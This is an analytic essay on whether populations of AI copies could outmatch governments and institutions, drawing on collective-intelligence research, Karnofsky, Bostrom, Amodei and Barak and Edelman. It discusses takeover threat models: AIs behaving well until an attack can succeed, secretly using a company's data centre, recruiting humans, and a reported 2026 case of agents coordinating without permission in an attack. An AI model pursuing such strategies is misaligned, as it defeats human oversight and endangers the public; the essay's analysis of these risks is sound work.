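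Kasparov won after 62 moves, but said he had never put so much effort into a game. He also admitted to reading the forum, which let him see what his opponents were thinking. The World team's organisation broke down towards the end. On move 58, Krush's recommendation did not reach the voters in time, and they chose a weaker move. Later, a move that would have given away the team's queen won the vote, but Microsoft rejected it because it believed that people had voted more than once.

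The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *Reinventing Discovery* (2011), compares the game with one the former champion Anatoly Karpov played against an internet team in 1996. That team had no advisers or forum and only ten minutes per move, and Karpov beat it in 32 moves. The later team played much better, which suggests that advice, discussion and time to think mattered a great deal.

The game shows that tens of thousands of people, most of them far weaker than Kasparov, could together make it very hard for him to win, which no typical member could have done alone. It also supports Yudkowsky's narrower point that adding people did not produce a player far above the best individual, although one game cannot measure a team's strength precisely. A government that badly needed to win at chess would have tried to hire Kasparov rather than hold a public vote. Institutions can often match the best person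 available by hiring that person, but hiring does not take them beyond that level.

### Are some groups generally smarter than others?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call this common factor general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Anita Woolley, Christopher Chabris and colleagues tested whether groups have an equivalent. They studied 699 people in two experiments, with 40 groups of three in the first and 152 groups of two to five in the second. The groups worked on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation.

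Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. In both experiments, a single statistical factor accounted for over 40% of the variation in their results. In the first, a group's score on this factor also predicted how well it played draughts against a computer, with a correlation of 0.52, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The members' average intelligence was a much weaker predictor.

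The factor was only weakly related to how intelligent the individual members were. Groups scored higher if their members were better at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes and if they shared the talking more equally. Groups with more women also did better, mostly because the women scored higher on the emotion-reading test.

Other researchers have disputed these findings. In 2017, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported three further studies with 312 people, in which the members' own intelligence explained about 80% of the differences between groups. The same year, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed earlier data and found little support for a single general factor. In 2021, Christoph Riedl and colleagues published a larger analysis of 22 studies, covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They found support for the factor, and found that how a group worked together mattered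 more than its members' skill. But Woolley co-wrote the analysis, so it is not an independent replication.

The way people work together plausibly affects what they achieve, but it is uncertain how large the effect is and whether a single factor exists. The studies also compare small groups with each other over only a few hours, so they do not show whether a well-run ministry of 10,000 people has a similar advantage over a badly run one, or how either would compare with a machine.

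### Where institutions do well and badly

Specialisation is probably the greatest strength of large institutions. A government can employ one person who knows about bridge corrosion and another who knows about fishing treaties, and neither has to learn the other's subject. An AI trained on most published writing might know a lot about both, so this advantage could shrink faster than their other advantages. It would last longest where the knowledge is secret or has never been written down, such as an engineer's memory of which bridge had problems last winter.

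Institutions can also correct mistakes that an individual would miss or refuse to admit. Auditors check accounts, appeal courts overturn judgments and voters remove governments. These checks work best when the checkers have different information and interests from the people they check, for the same reason that Condorcet's voters need to be independent.

Institutions can preserve what they learn for much longer than a human lifetime. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, points out that lawyers have spent centuries developing ways to reason about ambiguous language and to coordinate people with incompatible aims. A judge can use a precedent from 1850 without repeating the argument that produced it. Bakshi also draws on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who believes human intelligence depends on a "collective brain" that accumulates knowledge across generations. But much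 of this knowledge is in published judgments, textbooks and journals, so an AI can learn from it too.

Speed is a serious weakness of collective intelligences. A court system may decide a million cases a year, but a single case can take months. Hiring more judges would let the courts hear more cases at once, but it wouldn't make any judge think faster. According to AISafety.info, no number of people could program an operating system in one minute. An AI that can do a whole task by itself doesn't have this limit, though it may still have to wait for witnesses or experiments.

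Internal communication also becomes harder as an institution grows. Ten people can form 45 pairs, while 1,000 people can form 499,500, so they can't all keep each other informed. Most large organisations therefore have staff report to managers, who report to more senior managers. If news passes through three managers on its way to the top, and each passes on 80% of the important details, about half the details get there. *The UFAI among us*, another forum post, says companies are good at passing information down a hierarchy, poor at passing it up, and even worse at combining small clues that different people have noticed. Copies of an AI might share information more easily, but they would have coordination problems of their own.

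Finally, people in an institution often want different things. A health ministry may want fewer people to smoke while the finance ministry relies on tobacco taxes. An executive may reject a plan that would benefit the company because it could get the executive into legal trouble. The Arbital entry notes that very few companies use internal prediction markets, in which staff bet on outcomes such as whether a project will finish on time. It suggests this may be because the results often embarrass overconfident managers. In such cases, the institution has the information it needs, but the people in charge have reasons not to use it.

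Some delay and disagreement in government are deliberate. Legislatures debate bills and courts review them partly so that the people affected can object before a decision takes effect. A machine that drafted a better law in ten seconds would have outthought the legislature without giving them a chance to object.

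## The argument that AI could outmatch governments, premise by premise

A large population of AI copies might have the breadth of a large institution with much less delay. Writers who think such a population could outmatch a government differ in emphasis, but most of them rely on five premises:

1. AI reaches expert level in the skills that matter for gaining power.
2. It can run in very large numbers and at high speed.
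3. The copies can work together.
4. They can turn better thinking into real power.
5. Institutions cannot respond, or match the AI, in time.

The conclusion can be stronger or weaker. An AI that outmatched the government of a small country might still be no threat to the United States. Bostrom was interested in the extreme case, a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead in power large enough to overcome all opposition combined. It is not clear that any state has ever had one. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, but in those years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe and built a bomb of its own.

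If each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about 33%. This estimate may be too low, because strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. For example, a hundred million copies of an AI might outmatch a government even if each were no cleverer than an ordinary civil servant, and an AI that could design an unstoppable weapon might not need many copies.

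None of the premises is about motives. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky asked readers to suppose that AI systems try to overthrow humanity "for some weird reason", and considered only whether they would succeed.

### Expert skill in the right fields

Bostrom listed six "cognitive superpowers" that would be especially useful to an AI trying to take control of the world. In 2022, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman went through his list in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* and were less alarmed than he was.

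| Superpower | What an AI could use it for | Barak and Edelman's view |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving its own abilities | AI may well help, but progress may depend mostly on hardware |
| Strategising | Reaching distant goals despite opposition | Extra intelligence adds little, because the world is too unpredictable |
| Social manipulation | Winning people over, including those guarding it | Doubtful: being cleverer hardly helps to talk a dog out of a bone |
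| Hacking | Taking over computers, money and equipment | Plausible, but a job for engineers rather than leaders |
| Technology research | Developing weapons and surveillance | As for hacking |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to buy influence and resources | As for hacking |

Barak and Edelman accept that AI may far surpass people at hacking and research. They point out that companies and countries do not choose their leaders for these skills, so an AI could excel at them and remain in a subordinate role. But an AI that could break into every computer in an organization would be dangerous even if it did not lead that organization.

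An AI might not need all six abilities at the start. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter, notes that a system that was good at AI research might use that ability to build the social skills it lacked.

Karnofsky's argument requires a less capable AI than Bostrom's. His AI can do whatever a person could do while working remotely from a computer, and no single copy is much cleverer than a capable human. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a more capable system than Karnofsky's, which he calls "powerful AI". It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can, and carries out tasks lasting days or weeks without supervision. It has no body, but it can control laboratory equipment and robots.

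AI has already done expert work in some of these fields. Genewein and colleagues cite a project in which OpenAI's AI found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, and drafted repairs for them. Each flaw could let someone with limited access to a machine gain much more control over it. In another project, AI helped rewrite a 500,000-line program in a different programming language in under two weeks.

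Computers can check this kind of work quickly, which makes it easier to train an AI to do it. Feedback on strategy is much slower, since it may take a decade to find out whether a foreign policy has worked. Researchers can measure persuasion and short-range forecasting, but nobody has tested whether an AI could carry out a plan over several years while a government tried to stop it. The premise is therefore better supported for hacking and research than for strategy.

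### Numbers and speed

Karnofsky used a simple division to estimate how many copies of a model a developer could run with the computing power that had trained it:

copies running for a year = operations used in training ÷ operations one copy uses in a year

He assumed that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that running each copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The same amount of computing as training used could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds. A year has about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, so the developer could run about 317 million copies for a year, which agrees with his figure of several hundred million. That is more than 100 times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money to rent more machines and do research to fit more copies on each machine.

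The inputs are much less certain than the arithmetic. Karnofsky based them on Cotra's biological anchors report and assumed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036, as a single system from one huge training run. He assumed that training would use about ten times the report's central estimate of the computing power available by then, and that the computing power needed to run the system would be about a tenth of the report's central estimate. Both choices raise the number of copies, but he notes that the report's central assumptions, which imply a later arrival and a much larger training run, would raise it further.

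Recent models use far less computation. If training takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is 50 times the threshold in the Sanders-Casar bill, and each copy uses 2 × 10¹³ operations a second, the same division gives about 800,000 copies. That is 400 times fewer than in Karnofsky's estimate, because the training run is 2,000 times smaller while each copy uses only one-fifth as much computation.

These inputs are illustrative too. The first is roughly what outside analysts estimated for the largest training runs of 2025. The second would fit a model that uses 200 billion of its internal numbers to produce each token, which is a word or part of a word, and produces 50 tokens a second. Each token would take about two operations per number, or 4 × 10¹¹ operations. The copy would write about 37 words a second, some 15 times as fast as people talk, though many of those words might be intermediate reasoning.

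The calculation assumes that chips perform operations as fast in use as in training. But chips generating text often spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, which lowers the number of copies they can run. On the other hand, the calculation spreads the training budget over a year. If training took 100 days, the same chips could run about 2.9 million copies at once, for as long as the owner paid for electricity.

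A more important assumption is that the model is capable enough. If one copy cannot manage a project for a month, 800,000 copies may not be able to either. A model that can do this may need more computation per copy.

Eight hundred thousand copies would outnumber the British civil service. Running around the clock, they would work as many hours a year as nearly four million full-time staff. That would make them one of the largest organisations in the world, but still far smaller than the population Karnofsky had in mind.

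The number of copies a developer can run could grow quickly. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly trends: chips deliver 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, companies spend 2.5 times as much on them, and better methods get three times as much out of each operation. The product is about 11, which they round down to ten. If capacity grew tenfold each year, a developer that could run 800,000 copies of a model could run Karnofsky's 317 million a little over two and a half years later. All three trends are uncertain, and developers might use the extra computing power for research or larger models instead.

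In his 2024 essay, Amodei expected developers to be able to run millions of copies of a powerful AI by about 2027, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he asked readers to imagine being a national security adviser when this country had just appeared. It had 50 million inhabitants, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner or statesman, who could take ten mental steps for every one of ours. In thinking time, that is equivalent to 500 million people. But 50 million copies would need more than 60 times the computing budget in the illustration above, even if each copy needed no more computing power than a recent model.

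Numbers and speed are only part of what a machine might have over a human organisation. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence, all of which increase with computing power:

- **Input and output speed:** a language model can already take in several books in seconds.
- **Internal speed:** extra computing power can make a line of reasoning run faster, or let a system follow many lines at once.
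- **Memory:** an AI can keep far more in mind than a person and can memorise large parts of the internet.
- **Independence from hardware:** a system can move to a better computer, perhaps while it is running.
- **Exact copying:** a developer can copy an AI's memories along with its program, restore it from a backup, and start or stop copies as needed.
- **Shared experience:** copies can replay what other copies have seen and done, and identical models can exchange the changes that learning makes to their internal numbers.

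Machines also have disadvantages. Brains use analogue computation, which could in principle be more energy-efficient than digital computation. Genewein and colleagues also discuss Neil Lawrence's suggestion that people form deep, general ideas partly because they communicate so slowly that they have to compress what they know. A machine that can exchange huge amounts of raw data might not need such ideas and might never develop them. Training on human writing seems to supply some of them, but it is unclear whether that is enough.

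### Could the copies work together?

Even a million AI workers would be no match for a government unless they coordinated. Karnofsky assumes in Cold Takes that they would, but says little about how, beyond suggesting in a footnote that they could open email accounts and write to each other.

Copies of an AI have some advantages as colleagues. A minister has to recruit officials, train them and persuade them that a policy is worth carrying out. An AI could copy an instance that already understood the plan and had worked on it for weeks. Genewein and colleagues imagine huge collectives of nearly identical systems that share knowledge continuously, though they think varied specialists competing in something like a market are also possible. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another took part in a joint attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts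 AI models, so large-scale coordination without permission is more than theoretical.

However, copies of a model with identical abilities may not share the same aim. If one copy negotiates for a buyer and another for the seller, their instructions conflict. In Karnofsky's scenario, copies working for thousands of different firms would all have to abandon those firms for the same cause.

Communication also takes computation. A model uses roughly as many operations to read a token as to write one, so a copy that reads everything nine others write needs about ten times as much computation as one working alone. If every copy did this, the computation that could run 800,000 copies working alone would run only 80,000. Large groups of copies would have to rely on summaries and on something like managers, and would lose details, as ministries do. They might lose fewer details than ministries, because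 a manager could start with the memories of the copy it was supervising.

Copies of one model also share blind spots, which could be more dangerous in a conflict than in ordinary work. An opponent who found a message that fooled one copy could send it to all of them, whereas half a million human officials are unlikely to all fall for the same trick at once. Developers could reduce this risk by training groups of copies differently, as Amodei expects them to do for specialised work, but greater differences would also give less reason to expect the copies to stay on the same side.

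The premise is most plausible when one owner gives the copies a common task, as companies already do with groups of agents. It is much less certain when the copies belong to rivals.

### Turning thought into power

AIs acting on their own would start without a government's legal authority, money or soldiers, but Karnofsky describes how they might acquire power. They could earn money by trading on financial markets or inventing things. They could then persuade, pay or threaten people to rent servers and buy property for them, which would give them a "headquarters" that officially belonged to humans. There they could build robots, develop weapons and break into computer systems around the world until they could disable everyone else's equipment. This would be easier if companies and armies had already put AI in charge of vehicles, factories and drones.

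He answers the objection that AI has no body by saying that it could work through people and machines. Amodei gives a similar answer and adds that people already do a great deal for others they have never met in person.

People often cite the Spanish conquest of Mexico as an example of a small group defeating an empire. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with several hundred men, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. But he also had many thousands of local allies who wanted to be rid of the Aztecs, and smallpox killed a large part of the population. If the example is a guide, an AI would need many people with their own reasons to help it, as well as superior technology.

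People could also switch the machines off. Karnofsky accepts that this would make a takeover harder, because most of the servers would be in a few places that people could attack or shut down. But he suggests that a huge population of AIs could hide in a small space, perhaps underground.

Hiding large numbers of AI copies would be difficult with today's hardware. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, running 800,000 copies at once would take about 40,000 chips and 55 megawatts, roughly the electricity use of a small city. Karnofsky's 317 million copies, at the higher computation he assumes for each, would take about 80 million chips and more than 100 gigawatts, over twice Britain's peak demand. Better chips will reduce these figures. Karnofsky also suggests that AIs might secretly use a company's own data centre while appearing to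 do their normal work. Even allowing for better chips, this is more convincing, because the company would already expect the electricity use.

Even with secure machines, better thinking helps only as far as other things allow. Amodei compares intelligence to the pilots in an air force, who are of little use without planes. He lists five factors that can limit it:

- **The speed of the outside world:** cells and animals grow at their own rate, and experiments often have to follow one another.
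- **Data:** particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity:** nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead, however clever they are.
- **People:** laws, habits and governments can hold up things that would work technically.
- **Physical laws:** nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits over time. He gives the example of CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system known since the 1980s. It took another 25 years for anyone to realise that it could edit genes, which suggests that a lack of ideas was partly responsible for the delay. A commenter on *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, thought Amodei was still too cautious, because AI might devote many times more thought to a problem than our whole civilisation has.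 That much thought might reveal shortcuts people have missed, so it is uncertain how far the bottlenecks would limit AI, but this does not show that a shortcut exists in any particular case.

A hostile AI could ignore some human constraints that would bind an obedient one, such as the rules on clinical trials. But it would then have to work in secret, and a secret laboratory cannot easily order supplies, advertise for staff or report thefts to the police.

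The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected more generally, in a review of Bostrom's book, to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. *Superintelligence 8* quotes the review.

Barak and Edelman offer some evidence for this from Swedish army entrance tests, using figures from Dal Bó and colleagues. Men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had averaged 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and those who became members of parliament 0.7. If scores follow a normal distribution, these averages are at about the 80th and 76th percentiles. Doctors averaged 1.2, at about the 88th percentile, but earned only a third as much as the executives. Barak and Edelman argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information, leaders would come from the top 0.1%.

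The figures are evidence that people rise to power largely through qualities other than intelligence, such as persistence or an ability to win trust. They are much weaker evidence about machines, because comparing ordinary people with clever ones cannot show what a mind far outside that range would gain from its intelligence. Leaders also employ clever advisers, so a leader's own score understates the thinking behind their decisions.

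An AI might also be given power without seizing it. If a general lets an AI choose targets because it chooses better than the staff do, the AI already has part of the army's power. A minister who approves every one of an AI's recommendations without reading them has also given it power. Such delegation is probably the easiest way around the objection that power rests on position, because the people in those positions would hand over the work themselves.

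### Could institutions respond in time?

If a parliament takes six months to pass an emergency law, an AI that thinks ten times as fast as people has the equivalent of five years to prepare for it, and one that thinks 100 times as fast has the equivalent of 50 years.

There may not be much warning. Karnofsky expects some early signs of trouble, such as AIs caught stealing or exploiting security flaws, but doubts they would be enough. He compares this to a revolution, in which people put up with a government until they see a real chance of overthrowing it, and then act together quickly. AIs might similarly behave well until an attack was likely to succeed.

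On the other hand, a government does not have to outthink an AI to cut off its electricity. Governments can also move fast when they are frightened. In early 2020, many closed their schools and borders within weeks. But they would need to agree that there was an emergency, and they might hesitate to shut down data centres that their hospitals, banks and armed forces depended on.

Barak and Edelman's main objection is that institutions will have AI as well, so an AI trying to take over would face people equipped with very capable AI of their own. They distinguish short-term AI, which produces work that people can judge on its merits, such as a bridge design or software, from long-term AI, which pursues its own strategy over years. They think people with short-term AI could compete with long-term AI.

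To illustrate this, Barak and Edelman imagine two rival firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other is run entirely by AI. The AI-run firm wins easily only if an AI is much better than a person at long-range strategy. They doubt that it would be, because business and politics resemble the weather. A sophisticated model forecasts tomorrow's weather better than a simple one, but months ahead neither does much better than the seasonal average.

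They also doubt that the first firm would lose much by keeping a human in charge. People can often check solutions they could never have found, just as undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics, which took humanity thousands of years to discover. A human executive could therefore follow an AI's advice whenever it came with reasons the executive could check.

One reply, from a reader commenting on the essay, is that an AI needs only one strategy that people cannot counter, whereas the essay would have to show that no such strategy exists. Unpredictability may also matter less than the essay suggests. If nobody can plan ten years ahead, the advantage goes to whoever reacts best, and an AI could revise its plans every hour while a board of directors meets every month. Checking also takes time, so a firm that waits for a person to approve each decision may fall behind one that does not.

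Part of their case depended on how developers trained AI in 2022. Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and gets rewards for success, had worked poorly outside games and other simple settings. They argued that it would struggle with long tasks because success becomes rare. If every step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, a system completes 37% of tasks with 100 steps but only about one in 23,000 with 1,000 steps. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train agents that can complete software tasks lasting hours. That weakens this part of the argument, though these tasks are still far shorter than a political strategy, which takes years.

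How much defensive AI helps depends on the kind of attack. The AI that found flaws in Linux also drafted the repairs, and Barak and Edelman hope that people using AI could produce far more software that is mathematically proven to be secure. Amodei also sees some hope that defence can keep up in computer security, but he is more worried about biology. A disease spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment require governments to organise large numbers of people quickly.

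Rival AIs might also keep one another in check. If dozens of companies and governments have capable systems, an attack by one would face resistance from the others. Karnofsky replies in Cold Takes that this balance would not help if the AIs sided with each other against people, because the outcome would then depend on the total resources of AIs compared with those of humans. But such an alliance would be much harder to coordinate than cooperation among copies of one model. Systems trained by different companies, which might have been told to watch for attacks by the others, would all have to change sides without any of them revealing the plan.

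### Institutions that outmatch others by means of AI

A company or a state could also use AI to outmatch everyone else, and could do so much more easily than an AI acting alone. The owner would supply the money, the legal authority, the factories and perhaps the soldiers. Copies of the AI would not have to hide or form an alliance, since they would all be working for the owner. It would then be more accurate to say that one institution, rather than AI, had outmatched the others.

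Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that those who had superintelligence would completely dominate those who did not. He says a country can fall behind in one military technology, such as stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles, and make up for it elsewhere, but superintelligence would be different because it would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers.

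Amodei is worried about this too, and compares a war between a country with powerful AI and one without it to a war between humans and mice. He says AI could direct enormous swarms of drones, read all of a population's messages, influence people through AI they had talked to for years, and advise a leader on strategy. He is most concerned about the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, other non-democratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, including his own, Anthropic. He has a commercial interest in some of this, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and he wants to stop the sale of advanced chips to China.

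Companies come last in his ranking because they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state. The police could arrest a company's directors and seize its data centres, however clever its AI was. To outmatch its own government, a company would have to become so useful that no minister dared to act against it, or acquire the means to resist by force.

Nuclear weapons might protect a state that had fallen behind in AI. Amodei doubts that they would be reliable, because powerful AI might find ways to locate submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches, though he concedes that none of this may be feasible. An attacker would also need to destroy almost every warhead, since destroying 99% of an arsenal of 200 would leave two. His other argument is harder to answer, because a country that won control of another through surveillance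 and propaganda might never do anything drastic enough to justify a nuclear response.

A state could try to defend itself with drones and computer security. Amodei thinks these defences would work only if the state had comparably powerful AI, so the outcome depends heavily on how far behind it was. If two countries both increased their effective computing power tenfold each year, one that was six months behind would have a little under a third as much as the leader. That is a serious disadvantage, but much smaller than the one mice have against humans. The gap could become decisive if the leader's AI sped up its own improvement, turning a six-month lead into one of several years.

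A balance of power between states would not necessarily protect the people who live in them. Amodei fears that the world could divide into rival blocs, each too strong for the others to conquer and each in complete control of its own population. Until now, even the harshest governments have needed many soldiers, police officers and clerks to carry out their orders, and some of them have refused. A government that used AI systems instead would no longer depend on people who might refuse.

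## How far above human ability a machine could stand

How easily AI could outmatch a government depends partly on the capability gap, which is how far the AI outperforms a particular group of people on particular tasks. There are at least four ways to describe this gap, and the same gap can look enormous on one measure and modest on another.

### Ways to measure the gap

If people and machines can compete directly, we can measure how often the machine wins. Chess players do this with Elo ratings. The difference between two ratings predicts the stronger player's average score per game, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as ½:

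expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

Here *D* is the stronger player's lead in rating points. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 76%, 400 gives 91% and 800 gives 99%. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives 2,882 as the highest rating any person had reached and 3,558 as the rating of the best program in July 2020. That lead of 676 points implies an expected score of about 98% for the program against the best human. The estimate is rough because people and computers are rated on separate lists.

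Speed is easier to measure. If a lawyer takes five hours to draft a contract and an AI drafts an equally good one in 30 seconds, the AI is 600 times faster. But this doesn't show whether the AI could draft a contract that the lawyer couldn't.

*Clarifying and predicting AGI*, a forum post, suggests describing an AI by the largest group of people it can beat and how long the group has to work. Its author usually thinks of superintelligence as an AI that could beat all eight billion people working together for a year. DeepMind's standard, tens of thousands of experts working for ten years, also combines a group size with a length of time. The post also predicts that AI will be far better at short tasks than at long ones, so by the time an AI can match people on 100-hour projects, it should be much better than anyone at one-hour tasks.

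Finally, we can compare the machine's lead with the differences between people. The AI Futures Project does this when it requires a superintelligence to lead the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional. The size of that lead depends on how much people vary at the task. According to AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, the fastest runners are about twice as fast as mediocre ones over 100 metres and four times as fast over a mile. A robot that led the best runners by twice their lead over mediocre ones would run 100 metres twice as fast as the best human, and a mile two and a half times as fast.

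### "1,000 times smarter"

On 22 November 2026, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in a long post on X that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence that was "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field" (TheWrap, *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*). The day before, a mathematician at Anthropic had claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, with the help of the company's AI. Mathematicians were still checking the proof when Raj (2026) described Wang's reaction in *Superintelligence is arriving*. Wang thought AI no longer lacked the intelligence to surpass people in every field, but still needed specialist knowledge, practical integration and experiments.

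He didn't explain what he was multiplying by 1,000. The phrase would mean something different on each of the four measures.

| Measure | What a 1,000-fold gap would mean |
|---|---|
| Win rate | Odds of 1,000 to 1 against the best human, which is an Elo lead of 1,200 points |
| Speed | A year of human thinking in just under nine hours |
| Number of experts | The work of 1,000 experts, about as many as a large research institute employs |
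| Spread among people | A lead over the best humans 1,000 times their own lead over the median |

A system that could only do the work of 1,000 experts would fall well short of DeepMind's definition of superintelligence, as would an average mind running 1,000 times faster. On the last measure, Wang's machine would be 500 times as far ahead of the best humans as the AI Futures Project requires.

"In every field" is also a problem, because some fields have a ceiling. As Grace notes, English draughts, like noughts and crosses, always ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly, which a team led by Jonathan Schaeffer proved in 2007. At most, a machine can beat weak players more reliably than a human champion does. In a standard test of recognising objects in photographs, a trained person had an error rate of 5.1%. A perfect machine would be only 5.1 percentage points more accurate, although the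 gap would be infinite if measured as a ratio of error rates.

"1,000 times" only makes sense on a scale with equal units and a true zero. Length has both, so a ten-metre rope is twice as long as a five-metre rope whether we measure them in metres or feet. Elo ratings have no true zero. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would leave the predicted results unchanged, but a player who had twice another's rating would no longer have twice as many points. IQ has no true zero either. Psychologists set the average at 100. If they had set it at 500 and kept the same spread, someone who now scores 150 would score 550, and would seem 10% smarter than average instead of 50%.

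Even with a good scale for every task, someone would have to combine the results. Suppose an AI is 1,000 times as fast as a person at translation, ten times as fast at legal research and half as fast at settling a dispute between neighbours. Two legitimate ways of averaging these figures give very different results. The ordinary average is about 337, while the geometric mean, which is the cube root of their product, is about 17.

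In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that no formula could settle this. They define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but they see no principled way to decide how much weight to give each goal and environment. For any formula that produced a precise score, an equally plausible one would give a very different score. Claims that intelligence will grow exponentially have the same problem, because they need a single quantity that can grow. The Legg-Hutter measure provides one, but its weights are disputed and it has a maximum. If people already score more than a thousandth of that maximum, nothing could score 1,000 times as high.

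It can still make sense to call one mind more capable than another. An AI that outperformed people at every task would be ahead of them however we weighted the tasks, but we couldn't say it was 1,000 times as intelligent. Wang's worry about control doesn't depend on that number, since people might lose control of a system with a much smaller lead.

### Reasons to expect a large gap

Natural selection favours brains that help an animal survive and reproduce without using too many of its resources, so it need not have produced brains as intelligent as physics allows. Bostrom adds that people built a technological civilisation soon, in evolutionary terms, after they became intelligent enough to do it. We may therefore be close to the least intelligent species that could have built one.

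Brains also face limits that computers don't. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and a large brain needs a lot of food. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* reports that the human brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses 20% of its energy at rest, and 65% in newborns. A data centre can be as large as its owner can afford to build and power.

Signals in the brain are also slow. At 30 metres per second, a reasonable speed for a nerve fibre, a signal takes about five thousandths of a second to cross a brain 15 centimetres long. Light in an optical fibre travels about 1,000 kilometres in that time, so a machine as large as France could send messages from one end to the other as quickly as a brain does. A machine could therefore be much bigger and faster than a brain, but we can't infer from this how much more intelligent that would make it.

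People often compare humans with chimpanzees to suggest that a machine could far exceed human ability. Chimpanzees' ancestors separated from ours some six or seven million years ago, and our brains are about three times the size of theirs. The biological change was fairly small, but it left humans able to build telescopes, far beyond the stone tools chimpanzees use to crack nuts. Another change of the same size might have as large an effect.

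But much of the difference between people and chimpanzees comes from culture, which Henrich calls our "collective brain". Someone who grew up alone, without language or teachers, would not invent the telescope. The decisive change may have been gaining the ability to accumulate knowledge. A species can gain that ability only once, so further improvements to the brain might matter much less.

In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky argues that we picture intelligence as a line from the village idiot to Einstein because we deal only with other people. He draws a longer line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein close together near the left end and a long stretch to the right of Einstein. Bostrom uses a similar picture. If this picture is accurate, a machine that reaches the village idiot's level will pass Einstein soon after.

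The picture combines two claims. The first is that people differ very little from each other compared with the whole range of possible minds, and the second is that a mind could be far more intelligent than Einstein's. Evidence for the first claim doesn't establish the second. AI Impacts studied how wide the human range is but explicitly left open how far intelligence could extend above it.

### How wide is the human range?

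In some ways people are very alike. *Scaling laws vs individual differences* points out that the largest healthy human brain is less than twice the size of the smallest. In 1935, the psychologist David Wechsler compared people on many physical and mental abilities and found that the best were usually only two or three times as good as the worst, once the most extreme cases were excluded.

Their achievements vary much more. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study by William Shockley, which found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones. In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero while someone scored 100. A small difference in ability can still lead to a large difference in results, just as a runner who is 5% faster than everyone else wins every race.

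A comparison with apes gives a similar impression. *discussion how broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, a forum thread, cites a 1960s experiment in which chimpanzees needed about 1.7 times as much practice to learn a task as children aged four to six, who in turn needed 5.5 times as much as the best human learners. On that task, the human range was wider than the gap between a young child and a chimpanzee, though a single old experiment is weak evidence.

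AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* identifies a flaw in the common argument that, because human brains are so similar, engineers who can build a mediocre mind should soon be able to build a brilliant one. Every generation inherits new harmful mutations, so some people's brains work less well than others'. Breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. The paper's extreme example is a dead person's brain, which can closely resemble a living one even though it has no intelligence. AI reached that level long ago, but this didn't mean it was about to overtake living people.

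The history of game-playing AI provides more direct evidence. Machines reached the level of a human beginner at chess by 1957, and about 49 years later, in 2006, they achieved a higher rating than any person. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) found that the same progress took more than 30 years in Go. In draughts it took about 38 years. According to AI Impacts (2020), AI took about 20 years to go from beginner to high professional level in the computer game StarCraft.

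Progress has sometimes been much faster. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that image-recognition programs went from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in only three years, from 2012 to 2015. Both human standards were rough, since the untrained level came from five people and the trained level from the better of two annotators. But AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* found that programs for diagnosing an eye disease caused by diabetes, another visual task, started just below expert level and still took about ten years to reach it.

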